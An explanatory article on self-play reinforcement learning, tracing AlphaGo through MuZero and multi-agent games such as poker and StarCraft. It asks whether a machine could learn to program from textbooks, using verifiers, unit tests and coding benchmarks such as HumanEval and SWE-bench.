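# Self-play reinforcement learning and whether it could teach a machine to program from textbooks

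## What the question asks, and the ideas it rests on

In self-play reinforcement learning, a computer system supplies its own practice. It plays against copies of itself, or sets itself problems, and a training program then adjusts it according to how well it did. The method is best known from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that experts had thought such a result at least ten years away. AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still with only the rules and no human games to learn from.

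In programming, as in Go, a machine can check the result. A computer can run a finished program and compare its output with the correct output, much as it can count the points on a finished Go board. Developers now train language models on trillions of words of web text and public code. The question is whether a machine could instead learn to program as a diligent student might, from textbooks, a language manual and a lot of practice.

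### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small language model has about a billion. To train a network by example, a program gives it an input whose correct output is known and measures the error as a single number, the loss. The program then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss. It makes all these small changes at once, then repeats the process with the next example, millions of times.

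For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the correct output is the token that came next. A token is the unit of text a language model handles, about three quarters of an English word. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. At a probability of 0.25 the loss is 1.39, at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the correct outputs. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which any later training starts from. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the training text as essentially the whole web or a massive part of it, plus code repositories and digitised books.

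Reinforcement learning needs no correct answer to copy. The system tries something, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more or less likely to try it again. In its simplest form the rule is:

change in parameters ∝ (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes this attempt more likely)

Suppose a system writes four programs for one problem. One works and earns 1, the other three earn 0, and the average is 0.25. The working program gets a push of +0.75 and each failure gets a push of −0.25. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every push is zero and the system learns nothing.

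That case matters a great deal for programming, because a network with random settings and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about one chance in 10<sup>47</sup> of producing any particular ten-token program. Many different programs might do the job, but far too few to make success likely. In Go, by contrast, two players choosing moves at random will still finish their game, and one of them will win, so there is something to learn from the first game. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

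Go programs add tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The search uses a policy, which assigns probabilities to possible next moves, and a value, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given position. Plaat traces the pairing of look-ahead with a scoring function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The older method tried every move, while Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples some continuations and skips others. In a language model, the policy is the network that proposes the next token. Self-play with language models usually means two roles, a proposer that sets problems and a solver that answers them, and the same model can fill both.

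Self-play reinforcement learning needs a verifier, a program that decides automatically whether an answer is correct. In Go, the rules are enough because they define winning. Running a program, however, shows only that it runs. Checking that it does what somebody wanted requires a statement of what they wanted, which a person or another program has to write. Usually this is a set of unit tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Tests cover only the inputs on the list. For example, if a function should add one to every number in a list and the only test input is `[1, 2, 3]`, a function that always returns `[2, 3, 4]` will pass. A formal specification avoids this problem by stating mathematically what the program must do on every permitted input, and formal verification is a machine-checked proof that the program does it. The specification itself can still be wrong.

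### Three kinds of learner

Much of the disagreement about self-play and programming comes from people treating evidence about one kind of learner as evidence about another. The three kinds differ in what people give them at the start.

| Learner | What people give it | What it must find out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-only | Random starting settings, the rules and a reward | Everything else, including which programs are worth writing |
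| Textbook-only | Books, manuals and specifications, plus a computer to run code on | English, from those same books; whatever working programmers know and books leave out; most of its practice problems |
| Web-pretrained | Web-scale text and code, then a verifier but no further human-written problems | Which of its many half-reliable habits are correct, and how to combine them on harder problems |

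AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. The programming result that looks most like it used language models that had already been pretrained on web data. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, published in 2022, explicitly builds on the success of self-play in Go. The researchers had the models write programming puzzles and solutions, used a Python interpreter to discard the wrong ones, and trained the models on the rest. Test accuracy more than doubled. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can improve by practice, but leaves open whether a system without pretraining could learn to program this way.

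The question is about a learner trained only on textbooks. Phi-1, a 2023 Microsoft model, owed much of its fame to "textbooks", but another language model wrote them. Such synthetic data can pass on whatever the writing model learned from the web, and a strict textbook-only learner gets no such help. It also faces a difficulty that a human student does not, because programming books are written for readers who already know English and have some idea what a bank account or a shopping list is.

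### How much text is in a shelf of textbooks

A thousand programming textbooks at about 200,000 tokens each would total 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. The figure per book is reasonable. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of between 230,783 and 289,608 tokens per volume, depending on the tokenizer, across more than a million volumes that Google scanned for Harvard Library. At the lower average, a page holds about 630 tokens, so a 200,000-token book has about 320 pages. Most of those volumes are old, few can be about computing, and many programming books run much longer than 320 pages, but doubling or tripling the total would not change the comparison much.

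For web text, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) is an open collection of about 30 trillion tokens, 16 trillion of them in English, covering almost 200 languages. For code, the current public collection is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a 2025 crawl of 224 million repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the site where programmers keep and share their projects. Hugging Face reports that the training version, with near-duplicates and low-quality files removed, has about 4.9 trillion tokens, up from 550 billion in the previous edition.

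Individual models use only part of the available data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes an openly published model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, whose pretraining mix held about 450 billion tokens, some 80% of them from the web. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.6 trillion tokens for Mellum2's mix.

| Collection | Tokens | Equivalent in 1,000-book shelves |
|---|---|---|
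| 1,000 programming textbooks | 200 million | 1 |
| Pretraining mix in *OPEN-1B* | 450 billion | 2,250 |
| The Stack v3, training version (Hugging Face) | 4.9 trillion | 24,500 |
| Corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 10.6 trillion | 53,000 |
| English web text from Oepen and colleagues | 16 trillion | 80,000 |
| All their web text | 30 trillion | 150,000 |

These ratios overstate the gap somewhat, because much of the web is rubbish and textbooks are denser. Oepen and colleagues had people inspect samples by hand and estimated that between 29% and 43% of the English documents contained debris such as navigation menus or cut-off text. But even a strict filter leaves a great deal. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the Python files in their GitHub crawl by purpose. Files devoted to algorithms and data structures, the staple of programming courses, made up 3.7%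 of files and about 1.7% of tokens. If the same share held throughout The Stack v3, which is a rough guess, that dataset would contain some 80 billion tokens of textbook-like code, or 400 shelves.

In the same count, Tu and colleagues classed more than half of the Python files as tools (utilities, automation scripts and reusable components). Others handled web requests, analysed data, tested other code or stored settings. Textbooks would teach the algorithms reasonably well but would cover much of the rest thinly.

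A textbook-only learner would have to make up the shortfall by practice, which takes computing time but no human writing. Matching The Stack v3 token for token would take nearly ten billion attempted programs of 500 tokens each, a large number but not an absurd one for a machine. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether a learner gains as much from a token of practice as from a token of someone else's working code.

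### How researchers measure programming ability

"Able to program" covers a wide range of abilities, and the two tests most common in this literature measure very different ones.

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the name of a function and a description of what it should do, and unit tests (7.7 per problem on average) check the answer. In one problem, the task is to write `incr_list`, which adds one to every number in a list. The researchers wrote new problems because their model, Codex, had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-3, a general language model without the extra training on code, solved none.

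Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. For example, one attempt by Codex at summing the odd numbers in a list's even positions had a 17% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.83<sup>10</sup>, or about 84%. In practice nobody knows the true chance, and Chen and colleagues estimated it by drawing n = 200 attempts per problem and counting the number c that passed:

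pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If one attempt in 200 passes, half of all groups of 100 include it, so pass@100 is 0.5. With the same observed rate of 1 in 200, the simpler formula gives 0.39, and it underestimates pass@k on average.

The pass rate depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Pass@100 is a realistic measure when a verifier can pick out the correct attempt, but not when a user wants one answer. The higher figure is more relevant to a system that learns by practice, since one success among many failures is enough to give it a reward to learn from.

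*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can repair real software, using 2,294 problems from 12 widely used Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs a user's report of a fault or missing feature with the change that the project accepted in response. In one example, the login code of the web framework Django had to stop querying the database when no username was given. The model receives the report and the whole project, on average 438,000 lines of code, and must produce an edit. The edit is then checked with tests that the model never sees. Some of these fail on the original code and must pass after the edit, while others already pass and must continue to do so. The accepted repairs changed about 33 lines on average, so most of the difficulty lies in finding which lines to change.

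In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. By February 2026 the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked by hand, was 80.9%. However, OpenAI audited 138 of the Verified problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

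OpenAI also found contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. Given a fragment of the Django login report, its model GPT-5.2 reproduced the accepted fix, down to the condition in the new line of code. The company recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are also broken, some because the tests reject good work and others because they accept incomplete work. A learner rewarded by tests like these would train on the same mistakes.

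Contamination also makes it hard to compare learners. A web-pretrained model may well have trained on Django's code, its release notes and the fix itself, while a textbook-only learner would have trained on none of them. Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection method so that new problems could be added continually, and a fair comparison would need problems newer than anything in the web-pretrained model's training text. Even then, that model would have learned about the project, which is a real advantage in software work that general textbooks don't provide.

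## How Go programs reached superhuman play, 2016 to 2020

Two older programs had already improved by playing against themselves. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that scored positions by adding up weighted features of the board. Samuel listed 38 features in addition to the piece count, and the program used 16 of them at a time. Two copies of the program played each other. One, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, stayed fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's scoring whenever Alpha won. After 28 games, people described the program as a better-than-average player. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, used a neural network instead of a weighted list. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a network that started from random settings and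 received only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. That matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players only after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input.

Backgammon turned out to suit self-play learning unusually well. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, replaced Tesauro's learning rule with a much cruder one. They altered a network's settings slightly at random, had the altered version play the original, and moved the original a small step towards the altered version if it won. Even this produced a player that won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program, so they attributed much of the success to the game itself. The dice lead to varied positions, a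 draw is impossible, and even random play eventually ends. Go, like chess, has no dice, and self-taught programs in such games had tended to repeat the same kinds of game and remain vulnerable to anyone who played differently.

### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

Go is far too large to search exhaustively. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences, compared with about 10<sup>123</sup> for chess. A program can reduce the search by considering only a few promising moves at each turn, which needs a good policy, and by stopping after some moves and estimating the result from there, which needs a good value function. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained separate neural networks for these two jobs in three stages.

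In the first stage, the researchers trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games people had played online on the KGS Go Server. On positions it had not trained on, the network was right 57.0% of the time, while the best result from any other group was 44.4%. Given only the board and the recent moves, without the extra input features the researchers had designed, it was right 55.7% of the time. Small gains in accuracy brought large gains in playing strength. The researchers also trained a much simpler policy, which was right only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

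In the second stage, a copy of the imitation network played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The variety of opponents kept it from adapting too narrowly to a single style. Training used the reward rule described in the previous section, with a reward of +1 for every move of a won game and −1 for every move of a lost one. The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations for each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

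The third stage produced the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a whole game amounts to little more than one example. The researchers then had the self-play network play 30 million games and took a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Self-play was useful here simply as a source of data. The human collection was too small to supply such a dataset, because its roughly 30 million positions, at 150 moves a game, came from only about 200,000 games.

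### Tree search and the choice of policy

In the early form of Monte Carlo tree search, a program played many quick games from the current position to the end, choosing moves almost at random, and kept a record of which first moves led to wins. The record forms a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move the program has tried. Go programs of this kind had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, as Plaat notes. AlphaGo kept the tree and used its networks to decide where the tree should grow. Each simulation has four steps:

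1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is Q, the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy gave the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program may add it, and runs the policy network once to get P for each legal move there.
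3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the result from the new position. The fast, simple policy also plays one game from there to the end (a rollout), and the program averages the two results.
4. **Backup.** The program adds one to N for every move on the path and updates each Q to include the new result.

After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it visited most often from the root. The version that averaged the value network's estimate with the rollout result won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

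The researchers used the imitation network for P because AlphaGo played better with it than with the self-play network, even though the self-play network was a much stronger player on its own. They thought this was because the moves of many human players spread over several reasonable choices, while reinforcement learning pushes the probability towards the single move that wins most often.

An example with invented numbers shows why variety would matter. Suppose the best move in a position is an unusual one. The imitation network might give it a probability of 0.10, because a few good players would try it, while the self-play network, almost certain of a more familiar move, gives it 0.002. The bonus is proportional to P, so the unusual move starts with a bonus 50 times smaller under the self-play network, and the search could easily end before examining it. Giving nearly all the probability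 to one move does no harm when a network plays without search, as long as that move is usually right, but it leaves a search very little to examine. The researchers only presumed that variety was the explanation, but it fits another of their findings. The value network, which doesn't need variety, did better with games from the stronger self-play network than with games from the imitation network.

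Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network was trained on fast games that AlphaGo played using search. DeepMind repeated this training several times, using the improved program to play the games each time, and this procedure became the basis of the next design.

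### AlphaGo Zero: the search as teacher

In 2017 DeepMind stopped training its Go program on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random settings and received only the positions of the black and white stones as input. A single network now both suggested moves and evaluated positions. It produced p, the probability of each move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The program used no rollouts, so v was its only evaluation of a new position.

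The important change in AlphaGo Zero was that its network learned from examples produced by search. AlphaGo had learned first from human examples and used search only during play. At every position of every self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations guided by its current network. Because the search looked ahead, it usually found much better moves than the network would have picked unaided. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's result immediately, without running the simulations. The improved network gave the next search better initial guesses, so it looked further along the right lines and produced better examples again. Researchers call this kind of procedure policy iteration, and here the tree search is the step that improves the policy.

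One simulation shows how this works. At each position the program takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c<sub>puct</sub> × P × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

and c<sub>puct</sub> is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose there are only three legal moves, c<sub>puct</sub> is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. All the numbers are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
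|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.085 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.30 × 10 / 21 = 0.143 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 × 10 / 11 = 0.091 | 0.391 |

The network strongly favoured A, which has had most of the visits, but the few simulations through C have gone well. Simulation 101 therefore takes C and follows the same rule down the tree until it meets a new position. If the network evaluates that position at +0.41 for the player choosing between A, B and C, then C's average over its 11 visits becomes (10 × 0.30 + 0.41) / 11 = 0.31. C's bonus falls slightly, to 0.084, but its new total of 0.394 is still the highest, so simulation 102 also takes C. If the three averages stayed at these values, the formula would give C roughly 1,430 of 1,600 simulations, A 110 and B 60.

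Those shares, 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04, are the search probabilities, written π. The network had given C a probability of 0.10, and the search has come back with 0.89. Training narrows the gap by reducing this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the network's value estimate v and the actual result of the game z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. If the network estimated v = 0.15 and the player won, the term is 0.85², or 0.72. The second term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example it equals 2.13, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.42 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters (θ), multiplied by a small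 constant c, here 0.0001. It discourages extreme parameter values, which tend to make the network fit the training positions too closely.

Only one training target in the loss, the game result z, comes from outside the program. At first the network's outputs are noise, so the search they guide provides little useful training signal. But every game ends, the rules decide who won, and training moves v towards that result. Once v carries some information, the search can use it, and π becomes a useful target for the network.

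The program played games in batches of 25,000 and trained on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network in self-play only if it won more than 55% of the games, a margin that guarded against lucky results.

Go has no dice to vary its games, as backgammon does, so the researchers had to add randomness. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them. After that it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, P, at the root of every search, with a weight of one quarter. This gave even moves the network rated very unlikely some chance of a visit, and the search would still drop them if they were bad.

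### What the experiments with AlphaGo Zero showed

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. At 150 moves each, that is about 735 million positions, roughly 25 times the number in the human collection that had trained AlphaGo. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken months to train. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the time limits of the Seoul match and won all 100 games. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised neural-network chips (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

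The 100–0 score overstates what self-play contributed, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training four kinds of network on the same fixed set of self-play games. Changing to the newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

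For a cleaner comparison of human data and self-play, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games, with the human player's move in place of the search probabilities. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero ever did, reaching 60.4% on the KGS test positions, and it was better at predicting who had won professional games. It was also the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

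The result shows that, at least in Go, a network that predicts expert moves better does not necessarily play better. A network that copies people perfectly also copies their mistakes, and its training gives it no way to identify them. But the control network learned by imitation alone, so the experiment did not test whether human games make a good starting point for self-play.

AlphaGo Master comes nearer to such a test because it used the same network design, learning method and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but began its training with human games. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. For comparison, the researchers trained a larger AlphaGo Zero, again from random settings, for about 40 days and 29 million games. They then held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

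| Program | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | not stated |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point Elo lead over Master implies that it would win about 87% of their games. In a separate match with two hours a side, it won 89 out of 100. This does not prove that starting from human games held Master back, because Master also used AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed input features and rollouts, and any of the three could have made it weaker. It is safer to conclude that human games were unnecessary for reaching this level.

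After 29 million games of learning to copy its own search, AlphaGo Zero's network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker without search than with it (last line of the table). The program depended on being able to simulate future moves exactly and quickly, both in training and in play.

The self-play games also show the order in which the program learned. Three hours into the three-day run, it was chasing captures like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned which groups of stones can be saved and the value of influence over open areas. It found common corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer previously unknown variations of its own. But it was late to understand ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners meet in their first lessons. A self-taught learner need not follow a textbook's order, and may be slow to learn things that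 people find elementary. Superhuman play did not rule out blind spots either; researchers later found strategies that beat strong Go programs of this kind.

### AlphaZero: the same method in chess and shogi

Go suits this type of neural network because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and don't change when the board is rotated. Chess is less regular, since pawns move in only one direction, castling differs between kingside and queenside, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Shogi, or Japanese chess, also lets players return captured pieces to the board as their own. If the method had depended on the peculiarities of Go, it would have done poorly at these games.

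*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which made a few changes to AlphaGo Zero to remove what was specific to Go. AlphaZero predicts the expected result, counting a draw as zero, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning. It does not use rotations or reflections of the board. It updates one network continually, without the 400-game trial that AlphaGo Zero ran before each replacement. The search settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. Each of the three had its own network, which started from random settings.

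| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
| Wins, draws, losses in 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs of the older type, which combined human-designed scoring with a very fast search. In chess, with one minute per move for each side, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero compensated by searching fewer and better lines of play, and it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. Its Go result was more modest because its opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which was much weaker than the 40-day version.

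Training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation ones to train the networks. Self-play alone took about 170,000 chip-hours for Go, or 19 years on one chip, and 45,000 for chess, or about five years. With 800 simulations per move and 150 moves per game, the 21 million Go games required roughly 2.5 trillion simulations. That is in the same range as the number of tokens in a large pretraining collection, although a simulated Go position and a word of text are very different things. Self-play replaced human examples with an enormous quantity of generated experience, which was practical because a computer can apply the rules of a board game almost instantly.

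DeepMind later turned this family of methods on computer programs themselves, in a system called AlphaDev.

### MuZero: a search without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator to compute exactly what the board will look like after each move it considers. Such simulators rarely exist outside games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of moves.

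MuZero has three parts. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, together with any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. After the first part encodes the current position, the search runs entirely on hidden states.

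To train the model, the program takes a position from a recorded game and runs the model's second part forward through the next five moves of that game. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the recorded search probabilities, the predicted value with the final result, and the predicted reward with any points scored. The hidden state only has to hold what helps with those predictions, so it doesn't need to resemble a board.

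AlphaZero used the rules inside its search to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses its learned model for all three. Its search may consider an illegal move, but the network soon learns to give such moves almost no probability because they never occur in real games. The search may also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

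MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network for each evaluation. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with an exact simulator, even with ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training. The same method set a new record on 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program on 42 of them, but longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go, which would limit how far ahead it could usefully search.

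### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" is accurate if it means without human games or advice on strategy. People still supplied much else, which the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both list.

| Program | Human games | Rules inside the search | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | 30 million positions | Yes | Designed input features; patterns for the rollout policy |
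| AlphaGo Master (2017) | For the initial training | Yes | The same features and rollouts as AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Yes | Input laid out as a 19 × 19 grid; rotations, reflections and swapped colours treated as equivalent |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Yes | Grid layout; encodings of how pieces move; noise matched to the usual number of legal moves |
| MuZero (2019) | None | No | Grid layout; legal moves in the current position; real results of finished games |

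Some small design choices helped the programs. For AlphaGo Zero, the researchers used rotations and reflections to turn each position into eight training examples without playing more games. They took the network design from work on image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. In MuZero's chess version, they extended the input from the last eight positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws, some of which depend on how long the players have gone without progress. That choice required a person who knew the rules of chess, even though the program's search did not use them.

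People also decided how a game ends and who has won. AlphaGo Zero stopped any game that reached 722 moves and scored games with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite result even when the players have left territory unsettled. The usual human rules do not, because they rely on both players understanding the position. The program began with random play, which leaves much territory unsettled, so under the usual rules many of its earliest games would have had no reliable winner to learn from.

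MuZero searched without being given the rules, but it still needed an outside environment to play in and a result at the end of each game. In Go, one short rule decided the winner of all 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, but a learner practising on 29 million programming problems would need tests or a specification for each one.

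## Self-play beyond board games, 2017 to 2026

In Go, chess and shogi, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and a program can work out exactly what position any move leads to. From 2017 onwards, researchers applied self-play to problems that lacked some of these features. Poker players hide their cards, matches in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II take thousands of actions, Diplomacy players need allies, and drivers share the road with strangers. Self-play produced strong programs in all of these settings, but they often needed more human input than AlphaZero had.

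### Training that goes in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of a program to beat the current one. This guarantees progress only if a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes a class of games in which that fails. The standard example, which also appears in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), is rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again, so the fourth is identical to the first even though each version beat the one before it.

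One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new version against a mixture of all previous versions. Suppose the past versions are one rock and one paper. Paper is the best reply because it beats one and draws with the other. Once the mixture contains one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper, so scissors enters the mixture, and rock later becomes worth playing again. Over many rounds the mixture approaches a third of each, which no opponent can beat on average. Game theorists call such a strategy a minimax equilibrium. Fictitious self-play converges to one in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

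Poker programs rely on the same idea. A player who bluffs too often or never is easy to beat, so a good player bluffs in carefully chosen proportions. In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Neither program learned by copying human play, and Pluribus worked out its main strategy in eight days on one 64-core server.

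Noam Brown, who helped build both programs and later joined OpenAI, said in a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that their main limitation was failing to adapt to opponents. An equilibrium strategy beats everybody in the long run, but it wins less from a weak player than a human expert who adapts would. Brown estimated that a person can read an opponent's habits within a dozen hands, while the programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. Failing to adapt only reduces winnings in two-player poker, but it turned out to be much more harmful in games where players need one another's help.

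### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five play each other for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, which controlled all five characters on its side, trained by self-play for ten months and beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. The theory of two-player games still applies with ten characters because the five on each side share all their information and their goal.

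OpenAI's engineers gave their Dota 2 system more than the rules of the game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they hard-coded some decisions, such as which items to buy. They also added rewards for intermediate achievements, because a win or loss after thousands of actions gives little indication of which actions mattered. This practice, called reward shaping, requires someone to know which achievements lead to victory.

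StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. At each step a player has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions. DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%. The training used 12 agents with 32 of Google's TPU chips each for 44 days, or about 46 years of work for a single chip.

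StarCraft strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. It therefore built a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents trained to beat everybody and played more often against the opponents that gave them the most trouble. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter periodically restarted their training so that they kept finding new specialist attacks. By the end, the league had almost 900 members, most of them saved copies of earlier agents.

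Smaller experiments on one map show what the league added. Plain self-play reached almost the same Elo rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but it forgot more. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions was 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

Human games made a much larger difference. In the same experiments, an agent with no human data reached a rating of only 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight reasonably well with ground troops might do better with aircraft, but building them takes a long, exact sequence of steps, and if the agent then uses them badly, it will lose more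 often than before. Reward therefore pushes it back to ground troops.

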